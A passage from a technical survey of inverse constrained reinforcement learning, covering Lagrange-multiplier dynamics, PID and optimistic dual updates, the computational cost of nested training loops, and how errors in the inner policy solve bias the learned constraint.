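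The proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets gives the occupancy measure of some third policy. This policy's reward and cost are the averages of the original two, so it meets the average of the two budgets. The best policy for that budget therefore earns at least the average reward. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity implies that the duality gap is zero.

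The argument depends on randomised policies. If a driver had to take the same route every time, the best choice within a budget of 0.05 would be B, with a reward of 1. The lowest value of D(λ) would still be 1.05, so there would be a duality gap of 0.05. An uncertain model can also cause a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities lie within a range, and the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a point.

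Slater's condition fails in ICRL when the budget is zero, because no cost is below zero. It also fails when the learned constraint is too strict. For example, an untrained feasibility network often outputs values near 0.5 everywhere, which puts every policy far over a small budget. λ then rises with every dual step and never converges.

For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap in terms of ε, the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. The bound is proportional to ε/(1 − γ) and grows with the multiplier for the same problem with a slightly tighter budget. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and costs of at most 1 per step, the budget has to be tighter by 1. If the original budget is below 1, no policy can meet the tighter one and the bound is infinite. They also note that most policy networks output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so they can't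 represent every distribution. For example, a steering policy like this can't randomise between swerving left and swerving right without also giving some probability to driving straight on.

### Why the last policy can be wrong

Even when the duality gap is zero, knowing the right λ is not always enough to find the right policy. Without entropy, the correct λ for the three routes is 1, at which A and B both have a value of exactly 1. A solver given the reward r − λc may therefore return all A, all B or any mixture of the two, but only the mixture with 5% on A solves the original problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that a zero duality gap seems at first to make constrained reinforcement learning no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the search for λ. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that the right weights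 suffice the scalarization fallacy.

Dual steps don't settle on the mixture either. With a step size of 1 and no entropy, λ goes from 0 to 0.95 and then to 1.9, because the policy takes A every time. The policy then switches to B, and λ falls by 0.05 per step until it drops below 1 and the policy returns to A. Each cycle takes 20 dual steps and has one all-A policy and 19 all-B policies, so the share of A averages exactly 5% over the cycle even though no individual policy has that share.

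Many convergence guarantees concern this kind of average. To use it, a learner would store all the policies and pick one at random at the start of each episode. The outer update needs only trajectories, which could come from such a mixture, but Anwar and colleagues sample only from the latest policy. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute, because a network's output isn't linear in its parameters. Moskovitz and colleagues tried it on a two-state problem, and it failed to converge.

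The guarantee of Paternain and colleagues has a similar limit. They show that D(λ) comes close to the optimum after at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηκ) dual steps, where λ₀ is the starting value, λ* the correct one and κ the chosen accuracy. This guarantee covers the value of the dual problem but does not ensure that the last policy is within budget. The squared distance also makes the bound large for small budgets. On the three routes with entropy, where the same argument applies, reducing the budget from 0.05 to 0.01 roughly doubles the bound.

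Interleaved gradient updates can fail to converge even in simple games. Suppose one player picks x to minimise xy, the other picks y to maximise it, and both take gradient steps of size η at the same time. The solution is x = y = 0, but each round multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²), so x and y spiral outwards. Moskovitz and colleagues saw a comparable problem when they trained a simulated walker with a limit on its height. Single runs swung between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, although the average over several runs looked stable.

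Stronger guarantees exist under extra conditions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists two methods, RPG-PD and OPG-PD, whose last policy converges to the optimum when there is a single constraint and Slater's condition holds. Entropy regularisation also helps, because it makes the best policy unique for each value of the Lagrange multiplier.

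Very small budgets reduce cycling. Moskovitz and colleagues found that budgets close to the lowest or highest possible value cause few oscillations, because one objective dominates. With a budget of 0.01, only one policy in a hundred in the three-route cycle would be all-A. ICRL budgets are usually this small, but the benefit disappears if several attractive routes each carry a small learned cost, since the policy can then switch between them.

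### PID control of the multiplier

The ordinary dual step adds up all past excess cost, which engineers call integral control, and it tends to overshoot. λ rises while cost is above budget, so it peaks just as cost gets back to the budget. The large λ then pushes cost well below budget, λ slowly falls, and cost climbs again.

Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which makes the update a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

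λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess over budget, I is the accumulated excess, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The proportional term rises and falls immediately with the current excess, which damps the swings. The derivative term raises the multiplier while cost is still climbing towards the budget. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary dual step.

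The tests used Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot in most environments. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training in all four environments examined in detail, for every K_I below 0.1. Raising K_I alone also reduced the swings in cost, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Each setting had only four runs.

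However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On one task where a car drives to a goal, PID reduced the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the 99th-percentile episode cost rose from 64 to 83. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), λ oscillates if the proportional gain is too large and responds slowly if the gain is too small.

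If the budget is small and the first policy is unsafe, the accumulated excess quickly becomes very large, as *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes. That paper replaces the sum with a weighted average of past excesses, which prevents the build-up but gives up the main benefit of integral control. Once training settles, the average equals the current excess, so λ can stay positive only if the policy stays over budget.

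### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, updates the policy and the multiplier each with twice its current gradient minus its previous one. This assumes that the gradient will change again by the same amount. In the xy game, the change makes the path spiral inwards to the solution. With neural networks, the learner keeps a copy of its previous value network and evaluates it and the current one on the same data, because gradients from different batches aren't comparable.

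Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player is not enough in general. In terms of PID control, an optimistic dual step is a proportional-integral controller with K_P = K_I, except that λ can't be negative. In the xy game, with small steps against an ordinary gradient player, the path cycles endlessly when the gains are equal but spirals inwards when K_P is larger than K_I. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, often with a K_I of 0.001, which may be why changing the multiplier alone worked for them.

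The main test of ReLOAD used five simulated control tasks chosen because standard methods oscillate on them. Each method was scored on its reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. Over eight random seeds, ReLOAD finished with a higher average score than PID control, ordinary multipliers and a fixed multiplier set to its estimated optimum. In one task, a simulated walker learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it below the height limit. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the size of ReLOAD's advantage may not carry over to other problems.

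### Recent work on stability

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that results are highly sensitive to the choice of the Lagrange multiplier λ.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, extend PID control in two ways. Their controller starts with a budget equal to the policy's current cost and tightens it smoothly, and it keeps a running estimate of disturbances such as noise and changes in the policy. They combined it with four base algorithms on two driving tasks and measured how often cost exceeded the budget during training. PID did better than the ordinary multiplier in seven of the eight comparisons, and the new controller did best in all eight. With PPO on the task of pushing a box, the violation rate was 68% for the ordinary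 multiplier, 62% for PID and 42% for the new controller, with standard deviations of 11 to 19 points. The controller still needs tuning. On the other task, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

Yu and colleagues compute the multiplier λ afresh from each batch of episodes. They minimise a modified Lagrangian that gives extra weight to high-scoring trajectories and includes a penalty λ²/(2b), where b is a constant. The resulting λ varies smoothly with cost and can rise before the policy goes over budget. On a simulated Ant, the share of training updates over budget fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lagrange to 6.7%, with about the same reward and 1.5% more computing time. On a two-legged walker, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. λ changed more per update than under PPO-Lagrange, so costs can be steady even when λ isn't.

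Part of the gain comes from applying the penalty early. When Yu and colleagues replaced the adaptive rule on Ant with one that starts applying the penalty at about half the budget, 24.8% of updates were over budget, compared with 52.9% for a similar rule without the early start.

The inner solve in ICRL must find the correct constrained policy, because any bias in that policy carries over to the learned constraint. Yu and colleagues' method is guaranteed to reach the exact optimum only if b matches the correct multiplier, which is unknown in advance. Their experiments used b = 0.1 with a cost budget of 25. On the three routes, where a trip's cost is at most 1, that setting would keep λ below 0.2, far short of the required 3.63. To match the correct multiplier, b would have to be about 800.

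## What the nested loops cost

The simplest way to count the cost of ICRL is in environment steps. One environment step is one action in the simulator, along with the reward and next state that follow. When the loops are fully nested, the learner trains a policy to convergence before every dual step and takes many dual steps in every inner solve. With one inner solve per outer update, the total is

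environment steps = outer updates × dual steps per inner solve × training steps per dual step.

Suppose a constraint takes 100 outer updates to learn, each inner solve takes 20 dual steps, and each dual step needs 100,000 environment steps of policy training. The total is 200 million environment steps. Training the policy and the multiplier together, as PPO-Lagrange does, removes the factor of 20. If 100,000 steps per inner solve are still enough, the total falls to 10 million. Joint training may need more, because the multiplier changes while the policy trains. If it needs 300,000 steps per inner solve, the nested version takes about 7 times as many steps as joint training, instead of 20 times as many.

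### Step counts in published experiments

Kim and colleagues present their algorithm in fully nested form, with a complete run of ordinary reinforcement learning before every dual step, but their experiments used much less computation than that would require. For the speed limit, they ran 20 outer updates with 200,000 environment steps each, and for the position limit, 10 outer updates with a million steps each. Training the expert, which knew the true constraint, took 1 million and 2 million steps respectively. Learning the constraint therefore took four to five times as many steps as training the expert. The ratio is this low because each inner solve ran for only a fifth as many steps as the expert's training in the first task and half as many in the second.

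Hugessen and colleagues instead trained the policy for 5,000 environment steps, took one gradient step on the constraint, and repeated this for 5 million steps. They used this schedule for a method that learns a penalty and has no multiplier. They also ran a version of SAC that has a multiplier, training it for 3 million steps and leaving most other settings unchanged.

| Case | Outer updates | Environment steps per outer update | Total steps |
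|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, fully nested | 100 | 2,000,000 | 200 million |
| Illustration, joint training | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Kim and colleagues, speed limit | 20 | 200,000 | 4 million |
| Kim and colleagues, position limit | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 million |
| Hugessen and colleagues, penalty | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Hugessen and colleagues, multiplier | 600 | 5,000 | 3 million |

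The number of steps per outer update varies by a factor of 200 across the four experiments, but the total number of steps is always between 3 and 10 million. On Half-Cheetah, each outer update uses 5,000 steps, or five full episodes, which is far too few to train a policy to run from scratch. This works only because the policy carries over from one outer update to the next.

### A formula for the cost

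Liu and colleagues put the computational complexity of their benchmark's algorithms at

O(KL(M + N)/B).

K is the number of iterations, each of which updates both the policy and the constraint. L is the maximum length of a trajectory, M is the number of episodes that PPO-Lagrange runs per iteration, and N is the number of sampled and expert trajectories. B is the batch size, which the paper misprints as a second L. The O notation omits constant factors.

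Each iteration handles up to L(M + N) steps of data, or L(M + N)/B batches. With K = 100, L = 1,000, M = 100, N = 50 and a batch size B of 64, that is about 234,000 batches over all K iterations. The simulator has to produce KLM steps, or 10 million here. Doubling the batch size would halve the number of batches but would not reduce the number of simulator steps.

The formula also takes as given K and M, the quantities that depend on convergence. If the multiplier oscillates, the policy needs more episodes to settle within its budget, so M has to be larger. If the learned constraint keeps changing, K has to be larger. Liu and colleagues conclude that all four of their algorithms have similar complexity, including one that adds log ζ to the reward and needs no multiplier. This is true of the work per iteration, but the number of iterations could differ widely.

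### Running times

Liu and colleagues took 2 to 4 hours to run each random seed on the benchmark's simulated robots. They took 10 to 12 hours per seed on its two driving tasks, which are based on recordings of German motorway traffic and require a car to stay below 40 m/s or keep at least 20 m from other cars. Each job used 16 processors and a GPU on a shared cluster.

Repeating the runs greatly increases the total running time. Liu and colleagues compared four algorithms on five robots with five seeds each, for a total of 100 runs. If the quoted time is for one algorithm on one robot, these runs took 200 to 400 hours. The two driving tasks, with three seeds each, add 24 runs and another 240 to 288 hours. These totals exclude the extra experiments with noisy dynamics, unsafe demonstrations and combined constraints.

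Hugessen and colleagues report about 1.5 days per run on one GPU and six processors. In their appendix, they describe a run as five seeds in one sentence and three in the next. If a run was three seeds, one after another, each seed took 12 hours, at about 116 environment steps per second. At that speed, the fully nested illustration would take 20 days and the joint version one day. The real speed could have been from 39 to 193 steps per second, depending on the number of seeds and whether they ran in parallel.

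The two sets of times are not a fair comparison of algorithms, because the hardware differed and Liu and colleagues used PPO, while Hugessen and colleagues used SAC with one policy gradient step per environment step.

### How much of the time goes to the inner solve

None of these running times separates the inner solve from the outer update. Kim and colleagues name their GPU but give no running times, though they warn that a constrained inner loop can require more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

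In the settings used by Hugessen and colleagues, the learner takes 5,000 policy gradient steps on batches of 128 between two outer updates, so it processes 640,000 examples. The outer update takes one gradient step on a batch of 5,000. The constraint network is also smaller, with 64 units per hidden layer compared with 256 in the policy and value networks. As a rough estimate, the outer update therefore accounts for well under 1% of the arithmetic, even before counting the simulator.

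Some outer updates are larger. Each time Kim and colleagues revised the constraint, they took 250 gradient steps on batches of 4,096, or about a million examples. In the speed task, this was five times the number of environment steps in the inner solve. Processing an example with a small network usually takes much less computation than simulating a step and training on it, but this outer update may have taken a noticeable share of the time.

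The closest thing to a direct measurement is in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025), which uses a different kind of inner step. It starts with a controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety. A filter then changes each action as little as possible to keep the system safe. The filter relies on a neural network, the control barrier function, which scores the safety of each state. The full algorithm retrains this network after every change to the constraint. Yang and Sibai also tried a shortcut that trains it only once, at the end. Until then, the learner tries every action on a grid and picks the permitted one closest to the controller's choice.

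For a simple point robot, the shortcut reduced training time by 62%, from 578 to 218 (the paper gives no units). For a simulated quadrotor, it reduced the time by 20%, from 2,967 to 2,369, although the times varied considerably between runs. The grid search also takes time, so the inner step must have taken at least these shares of the full algorithm's training time. The shortcut had almost no effect on the point robot's performance, but it raised the quadrotor's collision rate from 9% to 17%. These shares may not apply to a Lagrangian inner solve, because Yang and Sibai's method uses known equations of motion and no reinforcement learning.

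Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward instead of a constraint, has a similar loop. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and Huegle, 2020) calculates the reward directly from the expert's action probabilities, without solving for an optimal policy under each guess at the reward. On a standard test problem, its algorithms were up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy methods. This suggests that the repeated solves took a lot of computation, but the speedup doesn't measure the inner solve's share because the new method changes the whole algorithm.

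### Several tasks

Each task needs its own inner solve, so ten tasks would take 100 million steps, compared with 10 million in the joint illustration. Running the tasks in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

In their ten-goal maze, Kim and colleagues avoided most of this computation. They divided the maze into a 10-by-10 grid and used a planner to find a route for each goal. They had already trained controllers to walk in each of the four compass directions, and these controllers followed the route. Each inner solve was a small planning problem, so the experiment doesn't show how much computation ten full solves per outer update would take.

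Their guarantee for unseen tasks would require far more than ten tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints, and the learner must estimate how much each one separates it from the expert on an average task. For every estimate to be within a tenth of the episode length with 95% confidence, the inequality in their proof requires about 2,100 tasks. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of tasks. This is a worst-case bound, and in the maze, ten tasks were enough to recover most of the walls.

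### Many candidate constraints

The methods so far revise a single guess. A Bayesian method instead estimates how probable each possible constraint is. As *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, it multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations. To compare a new candidate ζ′ with the current one ζ, given N demonstrations, the learner computes

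P(ζ′ | data) / P(ζ | data) = [P(ζ′) / P(ζ)] × Πᵢ [ζ′(τᵢ) / ζ(τᵢ)] × (Z / Z′)^N.

The first two factors take little compute. The last takes the most because it contains Z′, the normalising constant for the new candidate. With three routes, Z′ is a sum of three terms. Forbidding A reduces it from 11.1 to 3.72, so five demonstrations of B become about 238 times more likely. Finding Z′ on a grid takes a backward pass through the whole decision process, while estimating it on a robot would generally require training a new policy. A search through 2,000 candidates at 100,000 steps each would need 200 million environment steps, as many as the fully nested illustration.

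According to Liu and colleagues, earlier Bayesian methods were limited to discrete state spaces or toy problems such as grid worlds. Their variational method avoids solving for each candidate constraint. Its network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution over ζ(s, a), so it represents a range of constraints at once, and the learner trains one policy per iteration against samples from that range. However, the result only approximates the true posterior.

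Searching for a logical rule raises the same problem. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints that involve time, such as "avoid blue areas until you have reached a green one". It builds basic formulas from thresholds on the state variables and combines them into more complex ones. With κ state variables, there are 6κ + 8κ² basic formulas, which is 860 for a navigation task with 10 variables and 4,004 for a 22-variable task in which a gripper inserts a peg into a hole. Using only some of the variables reduces these numbers, but the search also generates many new formulas.

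Cho and colleagues call it intractable to compute a policy for every candidate formula, so they score each one on trajectories that the learner has already collected. A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it. Otherwise, its score is the share of the earlier policies' trajectories that it rules out. A genetic algorithm combines and alters the best formulas, and the learner trains a new policy only for the winner. This requires only one inner solve per round, but the outer step becomes a large search, with a separate optimisation to set each formula's thresholds.

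### Tuning and testing

Choosing settings also multiplies the number of training steps. Hugessen and colleagues tested SAC with a multiplier, using six combinations of learning rates on each of five robots. At 3 million steps per run, this took 90 million steps for every seed, and no combination worked well on all the robots.

Testing whether a learned constraint transfers to a new environment requires training additional constrained policies, which do not help to learn the constraint itself. Cho and colleagues trained one for each pairing of a learned constraint with a new environment. Their trajectory counts imply 100 such policies for navigation and 20 each for a wiping task and the peg task.

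### Computation and interaction

A method can use fewer environment steps by using more computing time, or the reverse. In Hugessen and colleagues' settings, SAC draws 128 stored examples for every new environment step. PPO relies on fresh data, so it usually needs more environment steps but less computation per step.

Extra interaction mostly adds computing time in a simulator, but it can be prohibitive on a physical robot. After learning a constraint in simulation, Cho and colleagues trained a real robot arm to obey it. Training took 4 hours and up to 10,000 steps for each tilt of the hole. At that rate, the 10 million steps of the joint illustration would take over five months of continuous operation, and the 200 million of the nested one would take about nine years.

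Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many samples a learner needs when it has to travel to a state to learn about it. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the learner can observe what the expert would do in each state the learner visits. From these observations, the learner estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, then works out which cost functions are consistent with both.

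Their first algorithm, BEAR, keeps an upper bound on the error in the estimated cost of every action. In each round, it uses this bound as a reward and solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which sends the learner to the places it knows least about. With high probability, the number of samples it needs is at most

Õ(σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the permitted error in long-run cost. The tilde means that the formula also leaves out logarithmic factors.

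Doubling the number of states doubles the bound, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. The discount factor matters far more because σ grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)². The bound therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)⁶, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a million times larger. σ also grows when some actions are only slightly better or worse than the expert's, because small differences in reward are hard to detect.

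In practice, the bound is very loose. For a 7-by-7 grid with four moves, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest reward difference of 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula gives about 24 trillion samples, leaving out the hidden factors. Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so this result doesn't show how many of those samples are necessary.

Their second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that might be optimal, meaning those with nearly the best reward and a cost close to the budget. Its sample bound is never worse than BEAR's and can be much better when the budget is small. In four grid worlds, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six exploration strategies to reach similar performance. However, the bounds don't include computation. In each round, BEAR solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, while PCSE solves a constrained one with two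 multipliers.

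## How errors in the inner solve reach the constraint update

Inner solves take most of the computation in ICRL, so researchers often stop them early. The next outer update compares the expert's trajectories with those of a policy that is only approximately optimal. Any difference between the two sets of trajectories changes ζ, whether it comes from a missing constraint or from poor training.

### Splitting the error

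Write g(τ) for ∇log ζ(τ). The likelihood gradient needs the average of g over the trajectories of the ideal policy π_θ. The learner instead computes ĝ, the average of g over M trajectories from the policy it has actually trained, π̂. Let π_λ be the policy that more training would produce if the multiplier stayed at its current value λ, and assume for now that the correct multiplier would give π_θ. Then

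E_θ[g] − ĝ = (E_θ[g] − E_λ[g]) + (E_λ[g] − E_π̂[g]) + (E_π̂[g] − ĝ).

The middle terms cancel, so this always holds. From left to right, the brackets contain the errors from a wrong multiplier, an unconverged policy, and a finite number of samples.

A poorly trained policy also makes the multiplier wrong, because each dual step uses that policy's cost. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses this effect for a known cost function. With K policy updates before every dual step, the number of gradient evaluations needed for an accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.75 for K = 2, and it approaches 2 as K increases. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, a second policy update reduces the count from about 3,200 to 560. The theorem assumes exact gradients and an initial policy that is already close to optimal.

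### A bound on the error

Suppose that g(τ) never has a norm above G. The multiplier and the unconverged policy together then contribute at most

‖E_θ[g] − E_π̂[g]‖ = ‖Σ (P_θ(τ) − P_π̂(τ)) g(τ)‖ ≤ G Σ |P_θ(τ) − P_π̂(τ)| = 2G · TV(π_θ, π̂).

TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of trajectories. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no trajectory in common. Averaging over M independent trajectories adds a root-mean-square error of at most G/√M.

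Long episodes weaken this bound. If two policies choose differently with probability 0.001 at each step, the total variation distance between their distributions over 1,000-step trajectories can be as much as 0.63. G can also grow with episode length, because g(τ) is a sum over steps.

Some differences between policies affect the constraint update much less than the bound suggests. Anwar and colleagues pass the output f of their constraint network through a sigmoid to get a value ζ between 0 and 1. The gradient for a single step is then (1 − ζ)∇f, which is close to zero wherever ζ is close to 1. Two policies can therefore behave quite differently in regions that the network already classifies as safe without changing the update much.

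### Multipliers that lag or overshoot

In the three-route example with ζ(A) = 0.1, route A has a learned cost of 0.9 and the other two routes have a learned cost of 0. A multiplier of about 2.56 reproduces the ideal policy exactly. The table compares this multiplier with one that has not risen far enough and one that has risen too far, with the policy fully trained in each case.

| Multiplier | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Distance from ideal (TV) |
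|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 (ideal) | 0.166 | 0.610 | 0.224 | 0 |
| 1 (lagging) | 0.447 | 0.404 | 0.149 | 0.281 |
| 6 (overshooting) | 0.009 | 0.725 | 0.267 | 0.157 |

The expert never takes A or C, so the downward pressure on log ζ for each of these routes equals the probability that the policy takes it. The lagging multiplier makes the pressure on A 2.7 times too large. The overshooting multiplier removes nearly all the pressure on A and raises the pressure on harmless C from 0.224 to 0.267. With G = 1, the bound allows an error of 0.56 for the lagging multiplier and 0.31 for the overshooting one, and the actual errors are 0.36 and 0.20.

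Both faults can occur in the same run. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes delayed responses and overshoots as inherent in ordinary multiplier updates. Its remedy is an extra penalty on the square of the current violation, which acts before the multiplier has had time to move. (PID control damps the swings in a similar way.)

An unconverged policy can produce trajectories similar to those from a lagging multiplier. A policy halfway between its unconstrained shares and the ideal ones takes A on 42% of trips, close to the 45% in the table. So the trajectories alone don't show whether the learner needs more policy training or more dual steps.

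With ten sampled trips, the measured share of A has a standard deviation of 0.12, nearly as large as the error from overshooting. With a hundred trips, it falls to 0.04. Sampling errors also tend to average out over many small outer updates, whereas the error from a lagging multiplier stays in the same direction until the multiplier catches up. The demonstrations are also a finite sample, and a better inner solve can't reduce the sampling error in them. Anwar and colleagues used 10 expert trajectories for Half-Cheetah and 45 for Ant.

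A wrong multiplier matters more when the constraint conflicts more strongly with the task. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a goal, with fixed-weight penalties for breaking rules. When the agent only had to keep looking at a marker, which hardly interfered with the task, it obeyed the rule at all seven weights they tried. When it also had to avoid lava, only 2 of 49 pairs of weights gave a policy that obeyed both rules and did the task well. With a third rule about running out of energy, none of 343 combinations succeeded. ICRL is closer to the lava case, because demonstrations are evidence for a constraint only if obeying it makes the expert give up some reward.

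### What happens over several updates

The next table shows ζ after five outer updates of step size 1, starting from ζ(A) = 0.1 and ζ(C) = 1. The multiplier stays frozen in the last two rows, and ζ(B) stays at 1 throughout.

| Policy used for the updates | ζ(A) | ζ(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.050 | 0.42 |
| Multiplier of 1 | 0.011 | 0.53 |
| Multiplier of 6 | 0.095 | 0.61 |

With a multiplier of 1, the outer updates keep pushing ζ(A) down, but they cannot make up for the multiplier being too low. The learned cost of a route is at most 1, so the penalty on A is also at most 1, and the policy keeps taking A on at least 42% of trips even when ζ(A) is almost zero.

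The multiplier of 6 increases the pressure on C in the first update, but as soon as ζ(C) drops a little, the high multiplier drives the policy away from C as well. After five updates, C is less constrained than under the ideal policy, so overshooting alone does not explain why learned constraints forbid too much.

Mistakes in places the expert never visits are hard to undo. The gradient for log ζ(A) is minus the policy's share of A, so it is never positive, and no later policy, however well trained, can raise ζ(A). Anwar and colleagues' regulariser covers only the demonstrations and the current policy's trajectories, so it stops acting on such a route once the policy no longer takes it. If ζ is a neural network, updates for other states may still raise or lower its value there.

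### From a strict constraint to an over-cautious policy

A neural network that lowers ζ in one place usually lowers it in similar places too, including some that the expert uses. Suppose this leaves ζ at 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.92 for C, and the budget is 0.05. The lowest constraint cost of any route is then 0.08, so no policy can meet the budget and every dual step raises the multiplier λ. At first the policy takes B most often, because B has the higher reward. Once λ passes 50, which takes roughly a thousand dual steps of size 1, the policy takes C more often than B, because C's constraint cost is slightly lower. At λ = 100, it takes C on 73% of trips.

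The next outer update repairs part of this damage. It raises ζ(B) because the expert takes B far more often than the policy does, so the expert's route recovers. But it also lowers ζ(C) more than three times as strongly as is ideal, and no term in the likelihood raises it again, so C becomes forbidden even though it is harmless.

The driving tasks of Liu and colleagues show what an over-strict constraint does to the policy, even without constraint learning. While designing the benchmark, they tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but in many recorded scenarios the car was already going faster than that at the start, so no policy could comply. When they tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 m, an agent that knew the true rule often drove off the road to keep its distance.

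Large multipliers also disrupt training. Roy and colleagues keep policy updates bounded by rescaling the reward and constraint weights to sum to 1, but this leaves the reward with almost no weight while the agent is still searching for a policy that satisfies the constraints.

In the constraint game of Kim and colleagues, the multiplier λ also affects the outer update directly, because the formula multiplies the gap between the learner's cost and the expert's by λ. A runaway multiplier would therefore make the constraint updates larger too. Kim and colleagues gave all the data equal weight instead and found that this worked well enough. They also met the infeasibility problem, since an early constraint could give the expert such a low cost that the policy, which had to match it, learned nothing. To prevent this, they added an allowance to the budget, starting at 20 for the speed limit and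 100 for the position limit, and reduced it to zero during training.

With these measures, the loop recovered from a cautious start. After one outer update on the position task, the policy earned 569 less reward and incurred 270 less true cost than the expert. After ten updates, it earned 72 more reward and incurred 134 less true cost than the expert. These are averages over three seeds.

Liu and colleagues found that the constraints learned on small grid maps were too large, but this is weak evidence for this feedback loop because they solved the inner problem by policy iteration, which is far more reliable than training a network. The likelihood favours constraints that forbid too much even when the policy is exact.

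### A mismatch that more training cannot remove

The split above assumed that the correct multiplier gives the ideal policy. This was true for the three routes only because just one of them had a cost. Using a multiplier λ replaces ζ(τ) with the factor exp(−βλ(1 − ζ(τ))), and when several routes have different costs, a single λ generally cannot make this factor equal ζ(τ) on all of them.

Suppose ζ is 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, with β = 1. Then λ must be 2.56 to match the ideal ratio of A to B, but 1.39 to match the ideal ratio of C to B.

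| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the likelihood | 0.187 | 0.687 | 0.126 |
| λ = 2.56 | 0.198 | 0.728 | 0.075 |
| λ = 1.39 | 0.397 | 0.509 | 0.094 |
| Budget of 0.05, with entropy | 0.037 | 0.930 | 0.033 |
| Budget of 0.05, without entropy | 0.056 | 0.944 | 0 |

The budget causes a larger discrepancy than the shape of the weights. The ideal policy has an expected learned cost of 0.23, so a budget of 0.05 rules it out. A solver that converges perfectly under this budget puts a pressure of 0.037 on A, a fifth of the correct value.

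The separate multipliers for each trajectory in Anwar and colleagues' proof would not help here. The proof sets λ to zero for trajectories whose cost is within the budget and lets it go to infinity for all others. With a small budget, this would put all the probability on B, which is not the policy the gradient requires either.

Their listed settings add to the mismatch. They include the entropy weight of zero and a budget of 0.0, which no policy can meet. If the learner used that budget, the multiplier could never fall. On Half-Cheetah, it would start at 1 and rise by at most 0.1 per dual step, since a trajectory's cost cannot exceed 1.

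Removing entropy also makes the policy change abruptly with the multiplier. With ζ(A) = 0.1 and no cost on the other routes, the policy switches from always taking A to always taking B when λ rises past 1.11. A small error in λ near that point can change the total-variation distance from 0 to 1.

This mismatch is sometimes harmless. A policy that maximises reward within a small budget rarely takes C, so C stays largely unconstrained, as in the constraint game. This may partly explain why Anwar and colleagues' method transferred well to other robots, though they did not test this. To match the target exactly, a learner could drop the multiplier and train an entropy-regularised policy on the reward r + (1/β) log ζ, which produces the required weights.

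### A sweep of learning rates

Hugessen and colleagues searched for good SAC settings without success, which is some evidence that the combined system can be fragile. They tried six combinations, pairing two learning rates for the constraint (0.0001 and 0.001) with three for the multiplier (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01). Their SAC version also performed worse overall than the PPO version by Liu and colleagues, whose maximum-entropy results they were trying to reproduce.

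A likely difficulty is that the correct multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards, because it is measured in reward per unit of cost. The variational method of Liu and colleagues collected a feasible reward of about 13,700 on Ant and about 7 on the pendulum. A learning rate that lets the multiplier reach the right level on Ant could make it overshoot by far on the pendulum.

The sweep cannot confirm this explanation, because Hugessen and colleagues plotted rewards and violation rates but did not measure the error in the constraint gradient. They also kept most other settings from a method without a multiplier. They report that Kim and colleagues had combined SAC with a similar algorithm but added steps to help it converge, such as alternating constraint learning with direct imitation of the expert. The sweep left these steps out. The better PPO results suggest that the failure is due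 at least as much to this implementation as to nested optimisation in general.

### The constraint game with approximate solves

Kim and colleagues' safety theorem assumes an exact inner solve, but it is easy to extend to an inexact one. Let vᵢ be the amount by which policy πᵢ exceeds its budget under candidate cᵢ (negative if it is under budget). Let u be the largest amount by which any round's policy falls short of the best reward available within the budget.

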